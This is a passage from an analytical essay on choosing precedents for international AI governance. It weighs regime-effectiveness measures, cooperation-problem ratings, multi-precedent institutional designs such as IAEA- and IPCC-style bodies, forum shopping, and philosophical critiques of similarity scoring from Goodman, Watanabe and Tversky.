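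The 1911 fur seal treaty shows how a reward can work. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it succeeded because Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop hunting the seals completely, instead of asking every party for equal restraint. A table that scored the problem only as "malign" would not point a negotiator towards payments.

### Measuring what a regime achieved

None of these findings means much without a measure of success. Compliance is a poor one, since states can fully comply with a treaty that asks for almost nothing. The Oslo-Potsdam measure, named after the cities where its developers worked, instead compares what happened with two outcomes that did not. One is what would have happened without the regime, and the other is the best result the parties could have achieved together:

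Effectiveness = (actual result − no-regime result) ÷ (best collective result − no-regime result)

Suppose emissions would have been 100 without a regime, could have been 40 at best, and were in fact 70. The regime achieved a cut of 30 out of a possible 60, so it scores 0.5. A regime that changed nothing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Helm and Sprinz set out the measure formally in *Measuring Regime Effectiveness* and illustrated it with European rules on acid rain.

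Of the three figures, only the 70 is observable. If emissions would have fallen to 80 anyway, perhaps because factories were switching to cleaner fuel, the same regime scores only 0.25. If they would have risen to 130, it scores 0.67. People who agree on the measured emissions can therefore reach scores that differ by more than a factor of two if they disagree about what would have happened without the regime.

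One way to estimate the missing figure is to use game theory to find a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no state could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Oran Young objected that a game may have several equilibria, that the method tends to assume the worst about states without a regime, and that it leaves out economic and technological change. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, accept the first and third objections but think the second is too general.

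In some experiments, people can keep a sum of money or put it into a common pool that grows and is then shared equally. Players who cared only about their own money would contribute nothing. On average, people contribute 40 to 60 per cent in a single round, and after five rounds the figure typically drops to 15 to 20 per cent. So cooperation without a regime may well exceed what a simple model predicts, though it may not last. Hovi and colleagues reply that players may care about more than money, in which case a better model would predict some cooperation too.

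Researchers have mostly asked experts to estimate the no-regime result. They can also simulate the decisions governments would have made without the regime, or start from earlier conditions and estimate how much of the later change the regime caused. Each method involves guesswork, but a wrong estimate matters less when the question is whether a regime improved. If actual emissions fall from 70 to 60, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.67 with a no-regime figure of 100, and from 0.25 to 0.5 with a figure of 80. The direction of change is the same, provided the error stays about the same over the period.

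That condition would be hard to meet for AI. If states agreed to limit the largest training projects and the projects then stayed small, the cause might be the limit, a shortage of chips, or developers finding cheaper methods. All of these could change within a year or two, which would change the no-regime figure too.

### Whose effort counts

Incentives also depend on how the parties' efforts combine. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett uses this to sort global public goods, which are benefits that reach every country, including those that did nothing to provide them.

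In a best-single-effort problem, one country or a small group can supply the good for everybody, for example by deflecting an asteroid. In a weakest-link problem, the result depends on whoever does least. Eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate the virus, because a single remaining outbreak could have spread again. In a total-effort problem, contributions add up, as cuts in greenhouse gases do.

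If three countries make efforts of 10, 6 and 2, the result is 10 in a best-single-effort problem, 2 in a weakest-link problem and 18 in a total-effort problem. Raising the lowest effort from 2 to 4 leaves the first result unchanged, doubles the second and adds about a tenth to the third. So in a weakest-link problem the stronger countries have good reason to help the weakest one, whereas in a total-effort problem each country is tempted to leave the work to others.

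Barrett treats agreements on common standards separately from agreements to refrain from something. Restraint often depends on the least compliant state, since one state that breaks a weapons ban can frighten others into breaking it too.

### The six precedents rated again

The next table applies these variables to the six precedents, with biotechnology split into its two regimes. The ratings are rough judgements, because the two research projects coded only two of these regimes, nuclear and climate.

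| Precedent and its problem | Conflict of incentives | Uncertainty about the problem | Capacity | How efforts combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: stopping the spread of weapons | Malign | Low | High: inspectors, and great powers in favour | Weakest link |
| Climate: cutting emissions | Strongly malign | Low on causes, higher on local damage | Low: no penalties, powerful states reluctant | Total effort |
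| Aviation: accepting each other's certificates | Mostly benign | Low | High | Common standard |
| Biotechnology: safe laboratory research, 1976 | Mostly benign | High at first | High where the state paid for the work | Weakest link |
| Biotechnology: banning biological weapons | Malign | High about what rivals are doing | Low: no inspectors | Weakest link |
| Internet: technical standards | Benign | Low | High | Common standard |
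| Finance: bank capital rules | Mixed | Fairly high | Medium: national supervisors apply the rules | Weakest link |

Rating the cooperation problem groups some precedents differently than rating the technology does. A table of physical traits would tend to put aircraft near nuclear plants, because both are large, expensive and easy to inspect. A table of cooperation problems puts aviation near the internet, because countries generally gain from accepting the same certificates, just as companies gain from using the same data formats. Nuclear and biological weapons differ greatly in cost and ease of detection, but they involve a similar conflict of incentives. Their cooperation problems differ mainly in capacity, which governments can build.

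Finance falls between aviation and weapons. Every country benefits when other countries' banks hold plenty of capital, but its own banks may win business if it lets them hold less. That makes bank capital a more malign problem than aviation certificates, though nobody gains from a banking crisis the way a state might gain from a secret weapon.

Two of the best-known models proposed for AI governance, the FAA and FINRA, fit this table badly because they are domestic bodies, which can act without another government's agreement. The conflict between a company's profits and public safety may be just as sharp at home, but the state has the power to settle it. Rating the cooperation problem between states is therefore little help in designing an American licensing agency, unless the agency's rules would put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign ones.

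### Three AI problems

A table that rates cooperation problems can't give AI a single score, because AI poses several of them. Setting shared technical standards, managing a race between states and preventing misuse by small groups involve many of the same models and chips but very different incentives.

| AI problem | Conflict of incentives | Uncertainty about the problem | Capacity | How efforts combine | Closest precedent |
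|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared technical standards | Mostly benign | Medium: measuring safety is difficult | Fairly high | Common standard | Internet or aviation |
| Race between states | Strongly malign | High, about the risks and about rivals | Low: the leaders would have to restrain themselves | Weakest link among the leaders | Nuclear or biological weapons |
| Misuse by small groups | Mixed | Medium | Uneven between countries | Weakest link, though one country can supply some defences | Finance, in part |

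The rating for a technical standard depends on the standard, although standards look like the easiest case. A common format for exchanging data between AI systems would largely enforce itself, as internet standards do. A standard for safety tests would not, because a model that skips the test works just as well and reaches the market sooner. Companies and governments that agree on how to run the test may still be tempted to skip it, so a problem that began as coordination becomes one of collaboration and needs monitoring. Advocates who cite the internet's engineers as a model for AI safety standards usually overlook this difference.

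The race between states has the worst ratings. Each leading state might prefer that everyone slow down, but each would gain most if only its rivals did. Uncertainty makes this worse, because governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and can't easily see what the others are building. The most powerful states would also have to accept the tightest limits, which makes them both potential "pushers" and potential "laggards" in the terms of the regime studies. The nuclear regime was in a better position because the great powers were mostly asking other states to hold back.

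The studies suggest that better knowledge of the problem could modestly improve the odds. If good knowledge softens the effect of malign incentives, a scientific panel like the IPCC could be worth having even though AI resembles climate change very little. Research on AI risks is also close to a best single effort, because one country could pay for it and publish the results. In the Oslo-Seattle data, regimes that had improved knowledge of the problem also tended to change behaviour most, with an average correlation of 0.59. Part of that correlation may arise because states that already cooperate well find it easier to do research together. Knowledge about the risks would also not reduce the second uncertainty, which concerns rivals' secret projects.

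Misuse by small groups is a less malign problem than the race, because hardly any government wants criminals or terrorists to have dangerous AI tools. It is still a weakest-link problem, because a model that one country allows a company to publish can be copied everywhere, so careful regulation elsewhere may achieve little. It is also partly an upstream/downstream problem, since the publishing country gets the commercial benefit while others bear some of the harm. If Mitchell's account is right, rewards would suit that kind of problem better than threats. Where a government lacks the staff to supervise its companies, training and money would help more than rewards or threats.

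A treaty modelled on nuclear arms control would therefore suit the second problem much better than the third, because it would concentrate on a few powerful states, which might not include the laxest regulator. Writers who would borrow from several precedents start from a similar observation.

### Evidence from fisheries and air pollution

The obvious objection is that most of the evidence concerns pollution and wildlife. Twelve of the 14 Oslo-Seattle regimes are environmental, as are all 23 in the other database. The two exceptions cover satellite telecommunications and nuclear non-proliferation. The regimes in both databases rest on legally binding agreements between states, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. The cases also predate modern AI, and their negotiators could usually expect the problem to look much the same a few years later.

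Defenders reply that the variables describe incentives, which can be the same whether the parties are catching tuna or training models. They can also point out that existing research already considers the role of companies. Mitchell and colleagues note that most accounts of the Montreal Protocol's success include chemical manufacturers' promise to stop making CFCs if the science showed that the chemicals destroyed ozone. Opposition from fossil fuel companies has hindered climate policy.

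The reply is convincing for some AI problems and weak for others. Breitmeier and colleagues acknowledge that such models have a fairly strong record on the environment and trade but seem much less useful for human rights. One likely reason is that a government that mistreats its own citizens does little harm to other governments, so they have no deal to make. The models were built for problems like a race between states. A government's use of AI to watch its own population is closer to human rights, and we would learn little from its malignancy score about how to restrain it.

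The reply also does not address speed. Breitmeier and colleagues tested whether an extended version of the model could explain changes within a regime over time. It correctly identified 72 per cent of the increases in effectiveness measured by behaviour in the Oslo-Seattle data, but it missed every decline in both datasets. That makes the model a weak guide to a field where a new technique might undermine an agreement within months.

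Both projects also studied only regimes that already existed, so their data cannot show how often states faced a malign problem and never reached an agreement. In an AI race, the first question is whether states would sign anything, and the second is how well the agreement would work. Success rates from existing regimes are probably too encouraging about the first question, because the hardest problems may never have produced a regime to study.

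The scores depend on expert judgement, which works better for some variables than for others. For regimes that appear in both datasets, Breitmeier and colleagues found no systematic difference in the ratings of malignancy, but more disagreement about power. Where the ratings differed, the International Regimes Database showed pushers in the stronger position about 70 per cent of the time. These experts had years of records to work from, whereas anyone rating the AI race today has to judge the intentions of governments that have strong reasons to hide them. Counting chip factories is easier, and a separate dataset on weapons technologies lets researchers test whether such traits predict which agreements succeed.

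## The case for borrowing from several precedents at once

AI will probably need both inspections, like the IAEA's checks of uranium stores, and research summaries, like the IPCC's reports on climate. The IPCC has no power to inspect, and the IAEA is poorly suited to summarizing climate research, so some writers see no reason to choose between the two bodies. They use a comparison table to find which part of which precedent suits each task, and they expect to combine those parts.

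Each row of such a table covers one function, usually scientific assessment, standards, monitoring, licensing, benefit sharing or emergency response. For each function, the table's maker looks for a body that already performs it, works out what makes that body effective, and checks whether the same conditions hold for AI. The fit is usually partial, so each row has to record which of the body's features to copy and which to leave out.

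Klein and Patrick go through a long list of precedents in this way in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The next table condenses some of their judgements and adds a row for licensing, which they do not treat separately:

| Function | Precedent | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | IPCC | Summarises research without recommending policies | Full assessments come only every six to seven years |
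| Standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | Common minimum rules, with audits of how states apply them | Covers a single industry, while AI affects nearly all of them |
| Monitoring | IAEA | Inspection by outsiders | AI has no equally narrow set of materials to track |
| Licensing | FAA | Developer must show safety before release | Can ground an aircraft, but nobody can recall a downloaded model |
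| Sharing of benefits | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Access to technology in return for safeguards | Countries can turn to a rival supplier of AI |
| Emergency response | Financial Stability Board, set up by the G20 in 2009 | Early warning without a treaty | Experts disagree about which AI dangers are credible |

Searching by function also turns up precedents that the usual six leave out. Klein and Patrick consider vaccine funds and asteroid defence. Asteroid defence is a reasonable example of how governments can prepare together for an unlikely disaster, though it would be absurd as a guide to AI as a whole.

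In a table like this, a combination that takes the best part for each function can never score lower than a single precedent. Suppose a scorer gives marks out of five for assessment, standards and monitoring. The IPCC gets 4, 1 and 0, the aviation body gets 1, 4 and 2, and the IAEA gets 1, 2 and 4. The best single precedent totals 7, while the combination totals 12. The higher total is therefore not evidence that the combined design would work. That depends on whether each part still does its job without the rest of the institution it came from.

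### Four institutions from eight functions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, rated functions against objectives before turning to precedents. Their table has eight functions and four objectives:

| Function | Spreading benefits | Harmonising regulation | Safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support safety research | No | No | Maybe | No |
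| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Distribute access to AI | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Set safety standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Help countries apply standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Control inputs such as chips | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

No function gets a clear "yes" for all four objectives, which is the basic argument for having more than one. Ho and colleagues then grouped the functions into four possible institutions, each with its own precedents.

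A Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the IPCC, would build scientific consensus. The main obstacle is a lack of science to summarise. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, but in 2023 there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI. Governments could also politicise the work more easily because the discipline was not yet settled.

An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents are the aviation body, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an informal group of governments that sets rules against money laundering. Standard-setting is slow, and states might not join. To encourage them to join, Ho and colleagues borrow an incentive from aviation. Countries close their airspace to flights from uncertified places, and they could likewise refuse AI imports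 from countries the organisation has not certified.

The third institution, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop AI or buy access to it for countries that companies serve poorly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for poorer countries. But it could also spread dangerous technology, and many of the intended users lack the infrastructure and training to benefit from access. The fourth, an AI Safety Project, would bring researchers together as CERN does in particle physics. But AI companies might refuse to open their models to people who could copy them, and the project could draw safety researchers away from those companies.

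This grouping does not follow from the ratings. Setting standards and monitoring compliance are rated differently on three of the four objectives, yet Ho and colleagues put both in one organisation. Someone who followed only the ratings would probably create two bodies, one like the aviation organisation and one like the IAEA. Safety research has a single "maybe" but still gets its own institution. Ho and colleagues grouped functions partly by how well they support one another, and they do not claim to have found the best arrangement. Their table lists the functions well but does not show which ones depend on each other.

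### Five security agreements compared

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, started from existing agreements instead. They compared five on their purpose, powers and governance, and on what happened when a member appeared to break the rules. Leaving out purpose, their findings look like this:

| Agreement | Means of checking | Who decides | A breach or dispute |
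|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Inspections | A board of 35 states, with 13 seats for those with advanced nuclear technology | An opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002; UN sanctions and a deal in 2015 followed, but the United States left the deal in 2018 |
| START treaties on nuclear arsenals | Inspections, satellites, exchange of data | The United States and Russia, by consensus | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
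| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine inspections, plus "challenge" inspections at short notice | A council of 41 states, usually by a two-thirds majority | Syria went on using chemical weapons and lost some of its rights as a member; Russian vetoes blocked action in the UN Security Council |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | None | All members, by consensus | Russia obstructed updates to the control lists, and the members have no procedure for expelling it |
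| Biological Weapons Convention | None; states report on themselves | Member states collectively | A Soviet weapons programme ran from 1973 to 1991, until defectors revealed it |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and they contrast the biological convention with the two regimes that have international inspectorates. Their cases support the narrower point that inspectors can confirm violations that informants reveal. An opposition group exposed the Iranian programme, and defectors exposed the Soviet one. The IAEA could then send inspectors to Iran, confirm the violation and report it, but the biological convention had no inspectors to send. An AI agreement that copied the inspections would therefore also need a safe way for employees and other informants to come forward.

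The comparison leads to two designs for AI governance. The United States and China could make a bilateral agreement with inspections like those in the START treaties. A broader body could reserve some seats for the leading AI powers and distribute others by region, as the nuclear and chemical inspectorates do. The last column shows a risk in each design. Russia cited Western support for Ukraine as its main reason for suspending the latest START treaty, so a dispute over another issue can end a bilateral agreement. A broader body may last longer but can still fail to act against a member with a powerful ally.

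Five agreements are a small sample, and Wasil and colleagues looked for cases where something had gone wrong, so their comparison is better for finding weak parts than for estimating how often a part works.

### Regime complexes, from climate to AI

A combination can grow piecemeal, without anyone designing it as a whole. Keohane and Victor (2010) describe one that did in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*. They place international arrangements on a spectrum from a single institution with comprehensive rules to a scatter of unconnected institutions. In between are regime complexes, whose institutions overlap and affect one another but have no common authority above them.

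Climate governance includes the UN convention, smaller clubs of large economies, World Bank funds, the IPCC and the Montreal Protocol. Some studies that Keohane and Victor cite found that the Montreal Protocol, an ozone treaty, had done more to limit warming gases than the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time. A government that considered only climate treaties as precedents would have missed the Montreal Protocol.

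Keohane and Victor give three reasons why no single climate regime emerged. Climate policy involves several different problems, and analysts who rate AI's cooperation problems separately treat AI the same way. States' interests differ too much for a comprehensive bargain to be worth the concessions. Governments that have invested in one body also resist moving its work to another.

Keohane and Victor do not assume that a regime complex is good. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* offers six criteria for judging one: whether its parts reinforce each other, whether anyone can hold members to account, whether the rules are suitable and members follow them, whether the rules are clear enough to plan around, whether it can survive shocks, and whether it keeps up with scientific knowledge. The climate complex ranked low on all six, but they still preferred a better version of it to any comprehensive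 treaty that governments were likely to accept. That preference is hard to test because no such treaty ever existed.

Klein and Patrick's Carnegie Endowment paper applies the idea to AI, and its design responds to three ways in which the International Civil Aviation Organization is a poor model. The aviation body covers one industry, while AI is used in many, so they would leave much of the work to existing specialists, with the World Health Organization handling AI in medicine and the aviation body handling AI in aircraft. Only governments belong to the aviation body, but companies build most AI, so the paper also draws on the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers have seats beside governments. The aviation body's near-universal membership rests on a treaty, and rivalry between the great powers makes such a treaty unlikely for AI. Klein and Patrick therefore expect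 the UN to set minimum standards while smaller coalitions adopt stricter ones.

They also predicted that a scientific panel would come first, because its job is fairly technical, and that collective security measures would be hardest. The UN now has such a panel, while governments have nothing comparable for security, so the prediction has held up so far.

### Whether a part works without the rest

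Critics object that the parts of an institution depend on one another, so a regulator can't simply copy the ones it wants. The IAEA's inspectors, for example, cannot punish anybody. They report to the agency's board, which can refer a case to the Security Council, and only the Council can impose UN sanctions. A regulator that copied the inspections without the Council's role could detect cheating but would have no means of deterring it.

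A table that adds up scores hides how much inspection and enforcement depend on each other, because their rates multiply. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of breaches and one in ten of those leads to a penalty, 8 per cent of all breaches are penalised. Catching every breach would raise that figure only to 10 per cent, while penalising half of the breaches already caught would raise it to 40 per cent.

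*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes the same argument about limits on AI training. People ignore rules that nobody enforces, enforcement without inspections encourages secret violations, and inspectors need clear rules to know what counts as a violation. Inspection methods may not be ready to borrow, however, because Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the chip-monitoring tools a treaty would need most are the least mature.

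Some parts of a precedent also depend on a bargain. Nuclear safeguards, for example, depend on offering states access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. During the Cold War, states without nuclear weapons had little choice but to accept these terms, because both superpowers wanted to limit the spread of weapons and no other supplier offered easier ones. An AI treaty that copied the safeguards without a comparable benefit would give most countries little reason to sign. If it offered a benefit but set strict conditions, countries might turn to a less demanding supplier.

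Defenders can reply that governments have reused parts of earlier regimes. Wasil and colleagues note that governments modelled the chemical weapons inspectorate on the IAEA, and the inspectorate has conducted inspections for decades. But copying can also fail. According to Cihon, Maas and Kemp's *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), the Kyoto Protocol took its system of targets and timetables largely from the Montreal Protocol. The system worked much less well for carbon dioxide, which had no equivalent of the cheap substitutes that had helped make it effective for CFCs.

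A better reply is to borrow parts that depend on each other as a bundle. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, examine the strengths and weaknesses of different forms of governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes their "NPT+" proposal as combining limits on the spread of advanced AI with norms for its use and a share in its benefits. A function table could show such dependencies in an extra column listing what each part needs in order to work. The drawback is that the bundles grow. If inspection depends on sanctions, and sanctions depend on agreement among the great powers, the smallest workable bundle may be most of the nuclear regime.

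Anthropic borrowed from a precedent on a much smaller scale in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had employee-like access to the company, and it likened them to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their access, since both groups work inside the firm they assess. But bank examiners work for public authorities, have a legal right to see a bank's records, and belong to agencies that can order the bank to change its practices. METR's staff have access because Anthropic agreed to it, and they cannot order the company to make changes.

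Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, METR can publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so the public received an important estimate that it could not fully check. This suggests that giving outside reviewers the access bank examiners have, without their legal powers, helps inform the public but gives nobody the means to stop a company that disagrees with its reviewers.

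### The weakest forum

Overlapping institutions create a different problem, because governments and companies can choose whichever one suits them. Political scientists call this forum shopping. In a long dispute over intellectual property and trade, developed countries moved the issue from a UN body for trade and development to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Cihon and colleagues point out that the United States has led most of the successful moves of this kind. An AI company or government that dislikes one body's safety rules could similarly promote a more lenient body as the proper place to discuss them.

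Cihon and colleagues compared a central institution with a decentralised system on six considerations. A central institution would have more political power and would be cheaper to take part in, which matters to poorer states and civil society groups that cannot attend every meeting. But central institutions are slow to create and adapt, and they struggle to combine broad membership with strict rules. The other two considerations, forum shopping and policy coordination, could favour either design.

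Their historical cases support both sides. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No body was in charge of both problems, so the contradiction lasted for decades. On the other side, 19 countries negotiated a 26 per cent cut in tariffs in eight months in 1947, while a round of talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. That comparison exaggerates the effect of adding more parties, because the later talks also covered many more subjects, but it is still a fair warning to anyone who hopes to include every country and every AI problem in one treaty.

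Cihon and colleagues treat the design of the central body as decisive. A well-designed body would be worth having, but a bad one could block better efforts for years, which they consider worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps without being told to. This is sensible, though it assumes governments would notice a failure in time to correct it.

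Forum shopping can also revive a stalled negotiation. Campaigners for a ban on landmines left the usual disarmament talks and obtained a separate treaty. Moving to a smaller forum need not weaken the rules either. The G7 founded the FATF in 1989 as an informal club, but countries can't easily ignore it, because banks tend to reduce their business with the countries it blacklists and its members' banks handle so much of the world's money. The International Monetary Fund and the Security Council later accepted its standards.

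Members currently lose much less by leaving an AI club. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) described a web of competing initiatives and called for enforceable commitments in place of symbolic ones. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that it promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", without deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The Paris Call borrows the FATF's small membership without the economic weight that made exclusion damaging. It may help with emergency response, where even a partial network of alerts is useful, but it gives a company that wants weaker standards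 no reason to change its mind.

Two weeks later, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A framework could reduce forum shopping if it set minimum rules that every other body had to respect. Whether a year is enough depends on which precedent governments borrow for the oversight. A panel that publishes reports could be ready in that time, since the UN already has one. Inspectors with a right to enter data centres would need a treaty. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, and at that pace the inspectors would start work in about 2037.

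## The case against scoring likeness at all

Anyone who makes a comparison table has to judge how alike two cases are, whether the table rates technologies, cooperation problems or separate tasks. Sceptics object to this step on two independent grounds. They argue that nobody can say how alike AI and nuclear technology are without first deciding which properties count. They also argue that people can learn something useful from a precedent even if AI barely resembles it.

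### Goodman's seven strictures

Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, made the first argument in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970; published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020). Each stricture rejects a use that philosophers had made of similarity. Similarity does not explain why a portrait is a picture of its sitter, since one coin closely resembles another without being a picture of it. Nor does it explain what makes differently shaped marks the same letter, what makes two very different performances the same symphony, or what makes a metaphor true.

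The remaining strictures, including one about prediction, matter more for comparison tables. Goodman is certain that the future will resemble the past, but does not know in what respect. Someone can draw a curve through several plotted measurements and any next point they choose, so every possible prediction continues some pattern. Likewise, whatever happens to AI regulation will resemble some precedent in some way, so knowing this in advance does not help predict what will happen.

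Another of Goodman's strictures is that every two members of a group can be alike without all the members sharing a trait. He imagines three discs, each split evenly between two colours: red and blue, blue and yellow, and yellow and red. Every pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Vermeer's table of four technologies contains the same pattern. The internet and encryption both have military and civilian uses, encryption and genetic engineering both pose serious risks, and genetic engineering and the internet both depend on physical assets that somebody can control. Yet none of the table's four traits gets a "yes" for all three technologies. Showing that each precedent on a list resembles the others therefore doesn't show that they have any one lesson in common.

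Goodman's last stricture is the most damaging. He argues that every pair of things in the world shares the same number of properties, so counting shared properties, a natural way to measure likeness, can't show that one pair is more alike than another.

### Why every pair shares 32 properties

Satosi Watanabe proved a general version of this result and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Goodman's version, which is easier to follow, treats membership in any set of objects as a property.

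AI and the six precedents make seven objects. Each object is either in or out of a given set, so there are 2^7, or 128, possible sets. A property that AI and nuclear technology share is a set containing both of them. That fixes two of the seven choices and leaves five free, so there are 2^5, or 32, such sets. The count is the same for any other pair. AI therefore shares exactly 32 properties with nuclear technology, 32 with aviation and 32 with the internet, and no precedent is closer to AI than another. With n objects, every pair shares 2^(n−2) properties.

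Counting differences as well still gives every pair the same score. Another 32 sets contain AI but not nuclear technology, and 32 contain nuclear technology but not AI. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, divides the number of shared properties by the number that at least one of the two objects has. The result is 32 out of 96, or one third, as it is for any pair and any finite number of objects.

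Watanabe's version starts from ordinary descriptions and lets people combine them with "and", "or" and "not", which avoids the objection most people will raise, that belonging to an arbitrary set is not a real property. Vermeer's four yes-or-no questions allow 16 profiles. Each combined description, such as "risky or hard to enter, but not both", picks out some group of those profiles, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, descriptions. A version of AI with high barriers to entry and no controllable assets matches nuclear technology on three of the four questions and genetic engineering on one. But across all 65,536 descriptions, it shares exactly 16,384 with each.

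Which descriptions are simple depends on where one starts, so the table's maker cannot settle the score by counting only the four simple rows. On Vermeer's rows, a version of AI that had low barriers to entry but did depend on controllable assets would have three matches each with nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering. The row "Is it risky?" could be replaced with "Are the answers on risk and dual use the same?" without losing any information, because anyone can work out the old answer from the new row and the dual-use row. But genetic engineering would then have only two matches, which would take it from a tie for first place to last. The internet would have two and a half, because its falling barriers to entry count as half a match.

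The new row is contrived, but the table's maker needs a reason to reject it other than how much information it holds. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, grouped his theorem with Goodman's puzzle about the invented word "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. In both cases, there is no logical reason to prefer the ordinary vocabulary to the odd one.

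One possible solution is to say that only some descriptions pick out genuine properties. The philosopher David Armstrong, for instance, accepted properties joined by "and" if something has both, but rejected those formed with "or" or "not". Blumson shows that these rules leave each object with a single property, so no two different objects are alike at all. He prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are.

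Goodman considers weighting too, but he thinks importance depends on who is asking. At an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about where they are going. Likewise, an arms inspector comparing AI with uranium wants to know whether anyone can count it, while an insurer wants to know how large a claim could be. They can choose different closest precedents for AI without either being wrong. In psychology, *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) discusses the criticism that people weight features differently depending on the context and the task, so there is no unique answer to how similar two things are.

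Naming the relevant property removes the ambiguity, but Goodman observes that it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary. Saying that AI and nuclear technology are similar in having military and civilian uses means only that both have them. If he is right, the rows of a comparison table contain all its information about the cases, and a total at the bottom adds only the maker's choice of rows and weights. Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, goes further and argues that there is no good way to combine likenesses in different respects into an overall likeness.

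### Why "AI is like nuclear" can sound stronger than the reverse

People still judge likeness, and their judgements are far from random. In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) reported an experiment in which 48 people rated how similar 12 vehicles were, pair by pair, while another 40 listed each vehicle's features. The more listed features two vehicles shared, the more similar the first group tended to rate them (correlation 0.68). Counting shared features worked here because the second group had already left out nearly everything that is true of a bus or a sled. Tversky thinks people always draw up a short list of relevant features before they compare anything.

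His "contrast model" describes what happens next:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

S(a, b) is how similar a seems to b. A and B are their sets of features, so A ∩ B is what they share, A − B is what only a has, and B − A is what only b has. The function f measures how prominent a group of features is, and θ, α and β are weights that can vary with the task. Only shared features count if α and β are zero, and only differences count if θ is zero. A supporter and a critic of the nuclear comparison could therefore agree on every feature of both technologies and apply the same formula, but still disagree about how similar the two are because they chose different weights.

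The weights also explain why the direction of a comparison matters. In "AI is like nuclear technology", AI is the subject. Tversky hypothesized that people focus on the subject, so its distinctive features count for more than the other side's, and α is larger than β. Suppose the shared features have a prominence of 10, AI's own features 4 and nuclear technology's own features 8, because people know its history better. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of AI to nuclear technology is 10 − 3.2 − 1.6 = 5.2, while the similarity of nuclear technology to AI is 10 − 6.4 − 0.8 = 2.8.

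Tversky tested this with Israeli students and 21 pairs of countries. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to "Red China" rather than the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the same pairs in opposite orders, and gave higher average ratings when the less prominent country came first. The model implies that "nuclear technology is like AI" would be the stronger statement if AI became the more familiar technology.

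Tversky presents the model as an account of how people judge similarity, not how they should, so the asymmetry doesn't show that nuclear institutions suit AI. It does suggest a modest advantage for tables, because a simple count of matching cells is the same whichever technology is compared to the other, even if the reader knows one better.

### The reply from relevance

People who cite a precedent usually care about likeness only because it helps support some conclusion, for example that inspectors could enforce limits on AI, and only some properties are relevant to that conclusion. This point is the best reply to Goodman and Watanabe, and philosophers of science have worked it out in detail.

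The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes how Mary Hesse, in work from 1966, set out analogies as a two-column table, with the familiar case in one column and the new case in the other. Likenesses run across the table, and connections between properties run down each column. Hesse argued that an analogy supports a conclusion only if the shared properties are causally connected, in the familiar case, to the property being inferred in the new one. She also required that the two cases have no known difference in anything essential to that connection.

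Paul Bartha's later model, from 2010, puts the downward connections first. An advocate must explain how the shared properties are linked to the conclusion in the familiar case (the "prior association"). There must also be reason to think the same link could hold in the new case (the "potential for generalization"), so a difference between the cases matters only if it breaks the link.

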